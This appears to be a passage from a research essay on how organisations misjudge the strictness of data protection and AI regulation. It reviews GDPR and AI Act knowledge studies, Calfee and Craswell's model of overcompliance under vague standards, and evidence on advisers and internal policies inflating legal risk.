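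Of the organisations in the study that had considered a technology and decided against it, 42% cited the effort of understanding compliance requirements. This is not direct evidence of overcaution, because a firm can find that effort too great without holding a false belief about the law. Fewer (23%) cited legislative requirements, which is closer to claiming that the law stopped them, but the ICO did not check whether it had. More (58%) saw no need for the technology. The technologies were mostly things like cloud storage, encryption and compliance software, rather than AI. The GDPR itself gives encryption as an example of a suitable security measure, so a firm that rejected it on data protection grounds would have misunderstood the law.

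In one of the ICO's 20 follow-up interviews, a parish council said it had stopped photographing young people for its social media because "it's not always possible to get everybody's permissions". This sounds like the mistaken belief that the GDPR always requires consent, but the council may know about the other legal bases and still prefer not to publish pictures of children without their parents' agreement. The interviewer could have found out by asking whether the council thought the law would let it publish a particular photo of a village fête without written consent.

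Interviews are better at showing how differently people can read the same text. For *Are we there yet?*, Sirur, Nurse and Webb (2018) interviewed 12 people, mostly senior staff in security, technology or policy, around the time the GDPR took effect. Large organisations and smaller ones that specialised in security found compliance doable, but other small firms struggled to work out what the law required of them. An executive at a Fortune 500 company liked the word "appropriate" in the GDPR because it makes a firm think about its own risks, whereas some small firms found such words unclear. One interviewee was certain their organisation had complied fully, and another thought nobody ever would.

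Sirur and colleagues could not check either claim. They recruited mostly through their own professional contacts, so firms with a poor grasp of the law were probably missing from the sample.

### Two tests of GDPR knowledge

Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2024), in *GDPR*, combined self-ratings with questions that had right answers. They recruited UK employees who had worked for the same organisation since before the GDPR and had heard of the law, and 102 of them completed the main survey in 2022. On a scale from 0 ("I know nothing") to 100 ("I am an expert"), they rated their knowledge of their company's duties at 48 on average. They did rather well on the questions: 99% knew that a company must keep data safe, 87% that it must limit data to what is necessary and relevant, and 79% that it must keep data up to date.

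Self-ratings predicted these scores poorly. In a regression by Buckley and colleagues, the employees' self-rated knowledge of compliance and their test scores on consumer rights together explained only about a fifth of the variation in their scores on company duties. This may be partly because most people scored high, which left little variation to explain.

The high scores are weak evidence that respondents knew the law. The survey's answer key treats six of the seven statements about company duties as true, so someone who believed the GDPR imposes every duty they were asked about would have got at least six right. The only false statement was that companies can keep data for longer than necessary, and agreeing with it would underestimate what the law requires. The survey could therefore identify people who thought the law was looser than it is, but hardly anyone who thought it was stricter.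 The answer key also treats as true the statement that companies must make data available to national security if asked. That is doubtful, because the GDPR largely leaves national security to other laws, so the 49% who answered "unsure" may have given the best answer.

The questions on consumer rights included invented rights, such as a right to collect small payments for one's data. Anyone who believes in such a right overestimates what companies owe people. Only 20% of respondents correctly rejected all the false statements, while 59% recognised all the true ones. Many of the other 80% answered "unsure", so they cannot all be counted as overestimating what the GDPR requires. The list of eight statements also included an ability to swim across the Channel and an instruction to click "yes" as an attention check, so only two of the false statements seriously tested knowledge.

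A cruder survey does show respondents both underestimating and overestimating the rules. Netimperative's *GDPR inertia* (2017) reports a test of 200 UK marketers, commissioned by the email company Mailjet a year before the GDPR took effect. The marketers put the maximum fine at about €5.2 million, when it was €20 million or 4% of global turnover, and 35% wrongly thought that marketing to other businesses was exempt. Yet 44% wrongly thought that any business with more than 250 staff had to appoint a chief data officer, and 32% thought they would have to guarantee that nobody on their mailing lists was in prison.

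An average of these answers would be meaningless because it would combine opposite errors. A marketer who thinks the rules don't cover business customers reads them too narrowly, while one who checks a mailing list for prisoners reads them too broadly. Beliefs about the fine belong in a separate category, because people can know exactly what a law requires and still underestimate the penalty for breaking it.

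Some of the 44% who held the belief about the chief data officer may have been remembering the Commission's first draft of the GDPR, from 2012, which required companies with 250 or more employees to appoint a data protection officer. The final law dropped that threshold. In correcting this belief, Netimperative says the requirement applies only where data is particularly sensitive, but the GDPR also requires an officer at public authorities and at firms whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale. Another headline figure, that 72% of marketers failed a question on consent, includes both those who answered wrongly and those who could not answer.

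### Testing people on the AI Act

*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could put AI systems in the right risk class under the 2021 draft of the Act. The 16 participants worked in AI-related fields, and seven of them had a legal background. Each participant classified four systems unaided, then four others using a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to a risk class. Half of the eight systems were obvious cases that the draft itself dealt with, and the researchers scored accuracy only on those.

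| Obvious cases classified correctly | Unaided | With the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| People with a legal background | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| People without one | 61.1% | 66.7% |

So non-lawyers got roughly four in ten obvious cases wrong, and lawyers did somewhat better. These percentages are less precise than they look, because each group classified only a few obvious cases. The percentages and the way the researchers allotted the cases imply that lawyers got 10 out of 14 right without the tree and 11 out of 14 with it, while non-lawyers went from 11 out of 18 to 12 out of 18. The improvement that Hanif and colleagues describe as practically useful was one extra correct answer in each group. *Tough Decisions?*, an earlier paper by Hanif, Constantino and colleagues in the proceedings of a legal informatics conference, reports the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

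Some participants were too strict. Several with expertise in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited, which fits van Rooij's finding that people equate their own norms with the law. Others were too lenient by the researchers' key. With the decision tree in front of them, nearly half of those who classified a system for recognising patients' emotions rated it as limited risk, when the correct answer in the key was high risk.

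That answer key is open to question. The 2021 draft listed emotion recognition as high-risk when used by police and border authorities. For other uses, it generally required only that people be told the system was in use. Unless the hospital system counted as a medical device that needed outside assessment, "limited risk" may have been the correct answer at the time. The final Act added emotion recognition in general to the high-risk list. Some participants who seemed to underestimate the draft may have read it more accurately than the people who marked their answers.

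Hanif and colleagues also included automatic speech transcription, the technology behind the consultancy's meeting summariser. Everyone who classified it with the tree agreed that it was neither prohibited nor high-risk, and disagreed only about whether transparency duties applied. These answers would have made a blanket ban on such tools hard to justify.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, used the final text of the Act and a larger sample of 78 practitioners at one company with over 100,000 employees. Each practitioner answered a series of questions in a web tool, which then gave a risk class. In the first round, the researchers watched 11 practitioners each classify a real AI system from their own work. The other 67 used the tool alone.

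The hardest question was whether a system is high-risk through product safety law, because answering it requires knowing what each of 20 EU laws covers. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named this one. The term "safety component" also caused trouble because the EU's machinery law defines it differently from the AI Act, so an engineer who knew the machinery law well could misread the Act without noticing. Participants also struggled with what counts as an AI system, direct interaction with a person, or synthetic content.

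When answering the question about prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. Schnitzer and colleagues report that this often led them to the wrong class. The class they chose was almost certainly too strict, since nearly any camera or chatbot could be used illegally. Engineers are trained to look for ways things can go wrong, so this overestimate may come from professional care rather than carelessness about the law.

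Participants opened the definitions and worked examples more than any other help. Links to the text of the Act helped least. Only 9% opened an expert's contact details, but in the questionnaire afterwards participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful feature, perhaps because they liked knowing that someone was available.

None of this shows how often the practitioners were right. Schnitzer and colleagues saw several people misclassify systems, but they measured confidence, clicks and opinions about the tool and did not publish an accuracy rate. An example can make someone more confident in a wrong answer if their system only resembles it on the surface. Letting people classify their own systems makes the task realistic, but there are no correct answers to compare against unless lawyers classify all the systems separately. Hanif and colleagues had correct answers but used one-line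 descriptions of systems that the participants had never seen, and some participants complained that they had to fill in the missing facts themselves. A better study would use real systems and pay lawyers to classify them.

The most recent test of knowledge comes from Romanian health care. Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, gave 109 clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff 20 questions about who is responsible when medical AI makes a mistake. Six concerned the AI Act. The average score was 11.6 out of 20. Of the respondents, 24.8% said they were familiar with the AI Act and 67.9% with the GDPR.

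A score of 11.6 is hard to interpret without knowing the question format, because guessing alone would average 10 on true-or-false questions and 5 on questions with four options. Popa and colleagues also marked answers only as correct or incorrect, so a doctor who thinks the law forbids relying on AI and one who thinks the manufacturer always pays could have the same score. One of the six legal texts behind the questions was the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. If any question treated that proposal as law, respondents whose answers were marked correct were mistaken about the law. The respondents all came from one university's clinical network and were not randomly sampled even within it.

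None of these studies reports what share of organisations overestimate or underestimate how strict the AI Act is. Much of the material for a survey to measure this already exists. For *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) wrote six short cases to test online tools that tell firms which duties they have. The cases cover emotion recognition at work (which is prohibited), CV screening, a customer-service chatbot, a spam filter, a model used only for research, and a provider of a general-purpose model. Respondents would have little room to underestimate how strictly the Act treats a spam filter and none to overestimate how strictly it treats a prohibited practice, but they could misjudge CV screening in either direction.

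The online tools are an unreliable source of correct answers for scoring respondents. Many firms presumably use them, since one had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao and colleagues examined 12 such tools and collected 48 reports from eight of them. The reports often failed to establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, and many used conditional language that left the answer open. A researcher who scored responses against these reports would mark some respondents wrong for giving a more accurate answer than the report did.

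## Telling a mistake from a reasonable response to a vague rule

A firm could answer every question on such a test correctly and still use AI less than the law allows. Many legal duties depend on words such as "appropriate" or "significant", and nobody can say exactly where a court would draw the line. A firm that understands this may deliberately avoid uses that come anywhere near it.

Whether such a margin is worthwhile depends on the likelihood and size of the penalty. Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out how in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. They had accidents, antitrust and securities fraud in mind, but their model applies to any activity that a firm can do more or less of.

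### When a margin pays

Let *x* be the amount of client material that the consultancy puts through AI tools. It gains B(x), and other people suffer an expected harm of L(x), for example from leaks of confidential information. Each extra unit of material adds less gain and more harm than the one before. The best amount for society is x\*, where one more unit would add as much harm as gain, so B′(x\*) = L′(x\*).

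The law sets a limit on *x*. A firm that stays within it pays nothing, and a firm that exceeds it pays for all the harm it causes, L(x). The firm has to choose *x* before it knows where a court will put the limit, but it knows the odds. F(x) is the chance that the limit falls below *x*, which is also the chance that the firm has to pay. Calfee and Craswell assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average result. It therefore maximises

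P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x).

The derivative is B′(x) − F(x)L′(x) − F′(x)L(x). At x\*, B′ equals L′, so the firm's marginal gain there is

[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*).

The term [1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) is the extra harm that the firm expects not to pay for. One more unit adds harm of L′, and the firm has a 1 − F chance of never paying for it, which encourages it to do too much. The term F′(x\*)L(x\*) is the expected cost of a higher chance of liability. One more unit moves the firm closer to the line and raises that chance by F′, and a liable firm pays the whole of L, so this term encourages the firm to do too little. If the total is negative, the firm does better by stopping short of x\* and so overcomplies; if the total is positive, it undercomplies.

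Suppose that B = 4x − x² and L = x². At the social optimum, 4 − 2x = 2x, so x\* = 1. Suppose also that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere within a distance *w* of 1. At x\*, F = 0.5, F′ = 1/(2w), L′ = 2 and L = 1, so the marginal gain is 1 − 1/(2w), which is negative when *w* is below 0.5.

If the limit lies within 0.25 either way, the marginal gain at x\* is −1. In that range F(x) = 2x − 1.5, so the derivative of P is 4 + x − 6x², which is zero at about 0.90. By giving up a tenth of the activity, the firm cuts its chance of liability from 50% to 31%. If the limit lies within 0.8 either way, the marginal gain at x\* is +0.375. The derivative of P is then 4 − 1.75x − 1.875x², and the firm chooses about 1.07. The same calculation for other values of *w* gives this pattern:

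| Limit lies within this distance of 1 | Firm chooses | Chance of liability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (known exactly) | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 31% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 1.07 | 54% |

A firm facing a slightly vague rule can make itself completely safe by cutting back a little, to the bottom of the range of possible limits. If the rule is very vague, a small cutback barely improves the firm's odds, so it stops trying.

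All six firms have correct and unbiased beliefs about the law. The firm still adjusts its behaviour here, even though courts are equally likely to err in either direction. Some earlier writers had suggested that courts' errors affect behaviour only if they lean one way.

People in a laboratory behaved much like the firms in the table. In *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016) made a legal limit increasingly variable and found that participants' choices first fell below the optimum and later rose above it. Participants overcomplied only when the variability was low. However, Baker and Raskolnikov note in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that the participants picked a point on a sliding scale that displayed the payoffs. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when they are given the odds, which most compliance officers are not.

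### A belief centred in the wrong place

A firm misperceives the rule if its beliefs about the limit are centred on the wrong value. Suppose courts would put the limit within 0.25 of 1, but the consultancy's lawyers expect it to be within 0.25 of 0.8. The lawyers' version of F(x) is 2x − 1.1, so the derivative of P becomes 4 + 0.2x − 6x², and the consultancy chooses 0.83. It thinks its chance of liability there is 57%, but the real chance is 17%.

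The firm now falls 0.17 short of the optimum. About 0.10 of this gap is a sensible response to a vague rule, and the other 0.07 comes from the misreading. A good seminar on the law would raise the firm's choice from 0.83 to 0.90. Only a ruling that fixed the limit at 1 would raise it to the optimum.

It is hard to infer a firm's beliefs from its behaviour. The firm in the table that chose 0.85 had exactly correct beliefs, yet it behaves almost like the mistaken one. A firm could also misread the law and still do almost exactly what the law was meant to achieve. For example, if its lawyers thought the limit was centred on 0.8 but could be up to 0.8 away in either direction, the firm would choose about 1.02.

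An organisation can misjudge what a vague rule requires without being careless. In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) model people who must take the care that would suit an average person, and who judge what is average partly from their own case. Those who can take care with little effort or expense assume that others can too, and so believe that the law demands a lot. A bank with a large compliance department might read "appropriate" safeguards in this way, while a five-person consultancy might assume that the word requires much less. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue that such errors can be useful, because the people who believe in the stricter standard are also the ones who can meet it easily. This suggests that not every misperception does harm, but the argument applies only to standards that depend on what is reasonable for a typical person, and not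 to errors such as believing that the GDPR always requires consent.

### Penalties that start near zero

In the model, the firm keeps a margin because going over the limit by a hair costs as much as all the harm it causes. Calfee and Craswell also consider a rule under which the firm pays only for the harm beyond what it would have caused at the limit. If the limit turns out to be *z*, the firm pays L(x) − L(z), which is close to zero for a slight breach. The derivative of P is then B′(x) − F(x)L′(x), and at x\* it equals

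[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*).

This can never be negative, so the firm never overcomplies. Being just over the line costs the firm almost nothing, so the penalty term for moving closer to the line disappears.

Schwartz's encyclopedia article *Legal Error* (1998) retells an example by the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, in which a cricket club should ideally build a ten-foot fence but the courts wrongly require eleven feet. If the club builds ten feet and pays only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, the extra foot would save it only the cost of injuries from balls that fly between ten and eleven feet high. That saving must be smaller than the cost of the extra foot, because ten feet is the ideal height. The club therefore builds ten feet, even though it knows the courts will call this too low.

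Such a penalty can make a firm too bold. In the worked example with *w* = 0.25, it moves the firm's choice from 0.90 to 1.13, because the firm still has a chance of paying nothing. A penalty of 0.5 for the slightest breach, half the full harm of 1, would bring the choice to exactly 1. With *w* = 0.8, that penalty would have to be 1.6. The correct penalty therefore depends on how vague the rule is, which a regulator would have trouble measuring.

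Raising fines because offenders often escape can also backfire. Writers on punishment since Jeremy Bentham have recommended this, so that the fine doubles if half of offenders pay. Doubling works for a penalty that starts from zero, and in the example it brings the firm from 1.13 to exactly 1. But doubling a fine equal to the full harm pushes the firm from 0.90 down to 0.77, when a fine of two-thirds of the harm would have been right.

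The kind of penalty a firm faces is partly a practical matter. Schwartz suggests that courts charge only for the extra harm when they can easily separate it from the rest, as with the fence, and otherwise tend to charge for all the harm. If a chatbot provider leaked a client's transcript, it would be hard to tell whether the leak would also have happened under a proper contract, so the firm might have to pay for all the harm.

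### When regulators pursue the worst cases first

In Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm's chance of facing enforcement depends only on whether it breaks the rule. Real regulators have limited staff and tend to go after the worst offenders. Baker and Raskolnikov call this targeted enforcement and ask whether vague law makes firms better or worse off under it, a question earlier models did not cover.

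In one model, a firm chooses a level of compliance effort *x* between 0 and 1, and the law turns out to require a level *a*. If the effort falls short, the chance of enforcement equals the shortfall, *a* − *x*. The firm minimises the cost of its effort plus the expected penalty.

Suppose the firm's effort is 0.5. If the law definitely requires 0.5, the chance of enforcement is zero. If the law is equally likely to require 0.3 or 0.7, the average requirement is the same, but half the time the firm falls 0.2 short, which raises its overall chance of enforcement to 10%. The other half of the time it does 0.2 more than necessary and gets no reward for it. Spreading the possible requirements further apart therefore always hurts the firm. For a small increase in vagueness, adjusting its effort up or down recovers almost none of the loss. The same holds if regulators pursue every breach but impose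 bigger fines for worse ones.

This result is about how firms fare and doesn't show whether they become more cautious. A firm that complains that vague AI rules cost it money may be right, even if it uses AI no less than it should.

Baker and Raskolnikov find support in a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, which asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Three quarters said yes. This result fits their model, but it would also fit if managers simply dislike risk, and the businesses could say yes without actually paying more tax.

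Two other kinds of uncertainty do no damage in the model. If a firm doesn't know how often inspectors will call or how large a fine will be, only the average matters to it, provided the firm is risk-neutral and its conduct doesn't affect either.

Vagueness can even help a firm that needs advance permission from a cautious regulator. Suppose the chance of approval equals the margin by which the firm's effort exceeds what the regulator thinks the law requires. If the firm's effort is 0.5 and the regulator is certain to read the requirement as 0.5, the firm has no chance. If the regulator is equally likely to read it as 0.3 or 0.7, the firm has a 10% chance, because half the time its effort exceeds the requirement by 0.2.

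Raskolnikov (2017) argues in *Probabilistic Compliance* that lower uncertainty tends to lead firms to take more compliant positions. If so, clearer AI rules would make some firms more careful, the opposite of what people usually expect when they blame vague rules for slow adoption.

### Playing safe without knowing the law

Most people do not know how likely they are to be held liable, and many hardly know the law. Stevenson (2004), in *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence*, argues that this ignorance makes people careful, because they avoid anything that might be illegal. He uses the idea to explain why criminal law deters people who have never read it. He also thinks the extra caution does society little harm in criminal law, since most things that come close to being a crime are no great loss. Outside criminal law, he accepts that uncertainty can deter useful activities. Summarising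 a meeting is useful, so deterring people from it would be a significant loss.

The psychology behind this argument is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (Baker, Harel and Kugler, 2004) describes the classic demonstration. An urn holds 30 yellow balls and 60 that are blue or red in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on yellow than on blue, as if there were fewer than 30 blue balls. But most would also rather bet on "blue or red" than on "yellow or red", which makes sense only if there are more than 30 blue balls. In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know.

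Baker and colleagues tested whether punishment deters people more when its likelihood or size is uncertain. Participants could take an action that earned them real money but might lead to a fine. Some knew that the chance of getting caught was 30%. Others knew only that it was either 20% or 40%, and some of these were also told the odds of each. In general, the less participants knew about the chance of getting caught or the size of the fine, the less likely they were to take the action. At least one of the three researchers had predicted the opposite. The finding also conflicts with Baker and Raskolnikov's result that risk-neutral firms are indifferent to such uncertainty, so that result may not hold where one nervous person makes the decision.

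Everyone in that experiment knew which action could bring a fine, but people often don't know whether what they are doing breaks an AI rule. *Are all legal probabilities created equal?* (2009) compares the two situations. Several hundred students in Israel and the United States read versions of a hypothetical scenario with the same expected penalty. They were less likely to comply when the law was vaguely worded than when it was clear but poorly enforced. Perhaps a vague rule lets people decide that it doesn't apply to them. The students had nothing at stake, and the study didn't compare the vague law with a clear, reliably enforced one. Still, this experiment is more relevant to AI rules than the previous one, and its results count against the idea that people act cautiously whenever the law is unclear.

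A lawyer may not be able to supply the missing odds. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* assumes that judges and lawyers both make random errors about what the law requires. It predicts that lawyers will give widely differing probabilities for the same case, and that each lawyer's estimate will follow their own opinion of who should win. An experiment with 215 law students and four cases largely confirmed these predictions. A firm that consults one lawyer may therefore mistake that lawyer's opinion for the odds, and two equally diligent firms can end up with beliefs centred on 0.8 and 1.2.

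### Personal blame and very large fines

Risk neutrality is a reasonable assumption for a large company facing many small fines, but less so for the person who signs off a tool. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion makes overcompliance more likely when the penalty covers the full harm. Personal blame has a similar effect. Suppose the person deciding for the consultancy would find the blame for a breach as painful as an extra penalty of 1, which is the size of the harm at x\*. With *w* = 0.25, the choice falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the bottom of the range, where liability is impossible.

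Penalties that start near zero help less in this situation, because even a small breach brings significant blame. With such a penalty and the same fear of blame, the choice is 0.84 instead of 1.13. A regulator can promise small fines for small breaches, but it has little control over how a board treats the manager responsible.

Even for a firm that is indifferent to risk, a penalty that starts from zero prevents overcompliance only if it doesn't rise too fast. If it rises ten times as fast as the harm, the firm chooses 0.82 and is more cautious than it was under the original rule. A firm that thinks mainly about the GDPR's maximum fine could behave as if the penalty were this steep.

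Regulators may not impose the maximum fine in a doubtful case. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) presents a model in which higher fines can make enforcers less willing to punish when the law is uncertain, so deterrence grows by less than the fine does. A firm that looks only at the maximum might understand its duties correctly and still be far too cautious because it overestimates the likely penalty.

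### Questions that separate the cases

Asking a firm what it thinks the law says, and how sure it is, helps distinguish a mistake from a reasonable response to a vague rule. A claim such as "The GDPR bans this" can be checked, while "We think a court would probably accept it, but we can't be certain" may accurately describe a vague rule. Vagueness is a plausible explanation if the firm hesitates only over uses that lawyers disagree about, but it can't fully explain why a firm would also forbid a clear case, such as a spam filter, on legal grounds.

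The lawyers who supply the benchmark can also estimate how likely a court is to accept the firm's position. Davis, in *Concept of Legal Uncertainty*, imagines asking ten people how likely a plaintiff is to win. If all ten say 50%, the outcome is uncertain. It is much less uncertain if all ten say 10% or all ten say 90%. For the summariser, ten answers near 50% would suggest that the consultancy's caution is a response to real doubt. If all ten put the chance that the summariser is lawful at 90% and the firm's own lawyer says 20%, the firm has probably misread the law. Widely scattered answers are harder to interpret, but they are a reason to distrust any single estimate, including the firm's.

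Another test is to show existing guidance to the firm. This does not make the law any clearer, so a firm that becomes less cautious after reading the guidance had probably misunderstood the law or missed something. A firm that had already read it and allowed for its gaps has no reason to change.

An authoritative answer, such as a court ruling or a regulator's written decision on the firm's own case, should change the behaviour of both the mistaken firm and the uncertain one. If the answer permits the use but the firm keeps its ban on the tool, the law was probably not the real reason for the ban, although the firm may need a few months to rewrite its policy and find the budget, or may doubt that the answer covers its product. Lifting the ban doesn't prove that the law was the reason either, because the tool may have become cheaper in the same month. The evidence is stronger if firms covered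 by the ruling lift their bans while similar firms that it doesn't cover keep theirs.

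## Finding where the misreading arises

If these tests suggest that the consultancy has misread the GDPR, someone still has to find out who misread it, because correcting the lawyers helps only if the mistake was theirs. They may instead have given careful advice that a compliance manager shortened into a ban, or a team leader may have described a sensible company policy to staff as the law.

### What regulators pass on

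A rule starts to change before it reaches the firm, because regulators rarely enforce all of it. An ethnographer spent more than a year studying how safety rules were applied in the construction industry of a provincial capital in southwest China, working as an unpaid intern with two inspection agencies and on three building sites. The official standard had 189 items in 19 categories. The agencies had only five and six inspectors, who could not check everything. They usually looked at paperwork, safety equipment, electrics and tower cranes, and if a site looked tidy, they checked little else. When they found violations, they gave oral warnings and, very rarely, written ones, but imposed no sanctions.

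The site managers knew the standard from their certification training, but they learned from inspections which parts mattered. Before one inspection campaign, staff at one site spent a week filling 25 empty boxes with safety records that had backdated signatures. The managers also had little power over the headmen, who led the work teams for subcontractors. The managers did not expect fines to change anything, but they kept issuing them because a fine was proof that they had done their job.

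The workers knew very little of the law. Of the 183 the ethnographer observed and interviewed, only 14 confirmed that there were rules on helmets, safety ropes and electricity, and none of the 14 could say whether the rules came from the state or the company. Yet 152 of the 183 were following the rules. Most of them said they did so for their own safety, for example to protect themselves from falling stones.

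So obedience does not show that anyone has learned the rule. AI users are less likely to comply by accident, though, because an employee who pastes a transcript into a personal chatbot account sees only a good summary, whereas a builder can see the scratches on his helmet. Three sites in one city cannot show how often rules get lost elsewhere. At these sites, people weakened a rule at each step when strictness would have taken time or caused them trouble, whereas a firm's advisers can profit from strictness.

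### What advisers gain from a threat

Langevoort and Rasmussen point out that lawyers earn more by telling a client it may go ahead, but only with their help in managing the risk, than by saying no. Hourly billing strengthens this incentive. They expect lawyers to overstate the risk most where it is noticeable but not high, where the law sets a broad standard instead of a precise rule, and where no other lawyer will see the advice. Much legal advice about AI probably fits that description.

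Even scrupulous lawyers work from skewed material. Published judgments leave out the disputes that people settled, dropped or never brought, and lawyers who write client newsletters find a risk more interesting than its absence. Lawyers also take each other's worries seriously, so alarm spreads. Langevoort and Rasmussen cite a 1968 American court decision that seemed to demand much more checking before a company sold securities to the public. It prompted a lot of alarmed commentary, but later, more lenient decisions did not prompt a comparable amount of reassurance. Their article is theoretical, and they acknowledge that they have no data on whether lawyers exaggerate.

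The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues did collect data on American dismissal law. Employers in the United States can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, but by the 1980s some courts let employees sue if, for example, a staff handbook had implied job security. *Professional Construction of Law* (Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger, 1992) used published cases in six states to estimate the real risk to employers, compared it with the risk described in legal and personnel journals, and found a "striking disparity". According to Langevoort and Rasmussen, the law reviews exaggerated least and the publications for non-lawyers most. This could be because personnel managers gained status from the threat, or because writers simplify for lay readers. Published cases also leave out settlements, so the real risk was somewhat higher than this estimate.

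*How Wrong Are Employees about Their Rights?* (Estlund, 2002) cites a study by the research organisation RAND that did include settlements. The study put the direct cost of wrongful-dismissal claims at about $100 per dismissal, but found that employers chose their staff numbers as if the cost were a hundred times as high. A later reanalysis suggested a much smaller effect on employment. Estlund replies that even if RAND was wrong by a factor of ten, employers were still greatly overestimating the risk. She concedes that their precautions may have kept the costs down.

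Most of these employers knew that the law let them dismiss people at will, but they apparently misjudged how often employees sue and how much the lawsuits cost. An investigator therefore also has to ask what people expect to happen if they break a rule.

Complaints about advisers and vendors were common when the GDPR was new. Nine months before it took effect, the ICO's *GDPR is an evolution in data protection, not a burdensome revolution* (2017) described misinformation and scaremongering, some of which "seems commercially driven". Denham (2017), then the UK's Information Commissioner, described well-meaning organisations that felt "like rabbits in the headlights" in *Consent is not the ‘silver bullet’ for GDPR compliance*. The Press and Journal's *setting record straight on major shift in data privacy regulation* later quoted her as blaming part of the fear on attempts to sell "off the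 shelf" GDPR products. In IT Pro's *Don't panic over GDPR*, Tim Turner, the founder of a training company, accused some sellers of using the theoretical possibility of a fine of 20 million to win customers, which a seller can do without misstating any duty.

These sources agree with each other, but Turner competes with some of the sellers he criticises, and a regulator would rather blame vendors than the law it enforces. *Does the GDPR really say that?* explains that Ireland's Data Protection Commission also came across enough rumours to correct them in a series of blog posts. That is good evidence that myths circulated, but not that sellers started them.

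There is even less evidence about advice on AI rules. The online AI Act checkers that Tao and colleagues tested often failed to settle what the user's duties were, which may send a firm to a lawyer but does not overstate the law. A direct test would repeat Edelman's comparison. A researcher could collect everything that a sample of law firms, compliance vendors and AI vendors published about one duty in one month, and mark each claim as too strict, correct, too loose or unclear. The sample should include AI vendors because they gain from a loose reading. If law firms and compliance vendors tended to be too strict and AI vendors too loose, self-interest would become a much better explanation than simple confusion.

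### From internal policy to supposed law

A compliance manager has to turn advice into something staff can follow. Edelman argues more broadly that organisations help decide what a law means as they do this. *Constructing the Content and Meaning of Law and Compliance* (2021), a handbook chapter, reviews the research that followed. Where a law is ambiguous, managers and their advisers interpret it by what makes sense for running an organisation. Their solution spreads among firms, which come to regard it as what compliance means. Eventually judges and officials also accept it as reasonable, and it influences the law.

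An overestimate of what the law requires can later become partly correct, as happened with internal hearings for employees facing dismissal. Personnel managers recommended these hearings as a way to get credit in court. According to Estlund, nothing in legal doctrine supported this advice at first, but the law later came to support it in part, especially on harassment. The same could happen with AI. If most large firms set up an AI ethics committee that no law requires, a court might one day ask why a particular firm had none.

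Personnel managers gained influence from these procedures. A compliance manager can gain in the same way from a strict AI policy, because it justifies staff and a budget and offers some protection from blame. Langevoort and Rasmussen doubt that a company's own lawyers will reliably correct an overcautious outside firm, since the in-house lawyers' incentives may also be skewed.

Employees then see the policy but not the reasoning behind it. In a national survey that Estlund cites, 83% of respondents thought it unlawful to fire someone "for no reason". Equating fairness with the law could explain that answer, but Estlund suspects that the internal hearings contributed. An employee who sees managers justify each dismissal at a hearing may reasonably conclude that the law requires a justification. She says she has no data for this and suggests checking whether the belief is more common in large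 companies, which are more likely to hold such hearings. By the same logic, staff who must fill in an "AI Act assessment" before they can use a spelling checker may conclude that the Act restricts spelling checkers.

People can also pick up a myth outside work. *The Dangers of Hanging Baskets*, a paper on press stories about British safety rules, traces two famous ones. In the first, a teacher made pupils wear goggles to play conkers, a game with horse chestnuts on strings, as a publicity stunt, but journalists who repeated the story usually implied that a regulator had imposed them. In the second, councils were said to have banned hanging flower baskets in case they fell on someone, although no council in the featured cases had removed any after a risk assessment. The paper argues that such stories served business interests that wanted weaker regulation. If so, a strict reading of a rule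 can benefit its opponents as much as the people who sell compliance services.

### What lay behind 272 refusals

An investigator who traces a refusal back through these steps will often find several causes. The best record of this comes from the Challenge Panel of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which attributed more than twice as many refusals to excuses or poor customer service as to over-interpretation.

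Dunlop coded each case on 48 items. Twelve were the HSE's own categories, such as the date, the sector and the Panel's verdict. The other 36 included who was affected, how much press attention the case received, and signs of a weakness in the organisation. A case could show several of these signs, which were administrative (fear of legal action, avoiding a cost), analytical (a "better safe than sorry" attitude, belief in a rule that did not exist) or communicative (an identifiable person who could be blamed for deciding otherwise).

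Dunlop reports how the cases with each sign divide among the verdicts. Turning her counts round gives the share of cases under each of the three main verdicts that showed the sign, with the number of cases in brackets:

| Sign in the case | All cases (272) | Over-interpretation (55) | Excuse or poor service (123) | Poor communication (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better safe than sorry" | 59% | 75% | 45% | 68% |
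| Someone who could be blamed | 37% | 36% | 38% | 39% |
| A rule wrongly assumed to exist | 32% | 62% | 22% | 31% |
| Fear of legal action | 28% | 49% | 18% | 32% |
| Avoiding a cost | 25% | 15% | 38% | 14% |

Fear of legal action was more than twice as common in over-interpretations as in excuses, and the reverse was true of saving money. Fear of personal blame was about equally common in every category, so it does not help to tell a mistake from an excuse. Dunlop's summary describes the "better safe than sorry" attitude as especially strong in cases of poor customer service, but her figures contradict this. Excuses include the most cases with that attitude only because there were so many of them.

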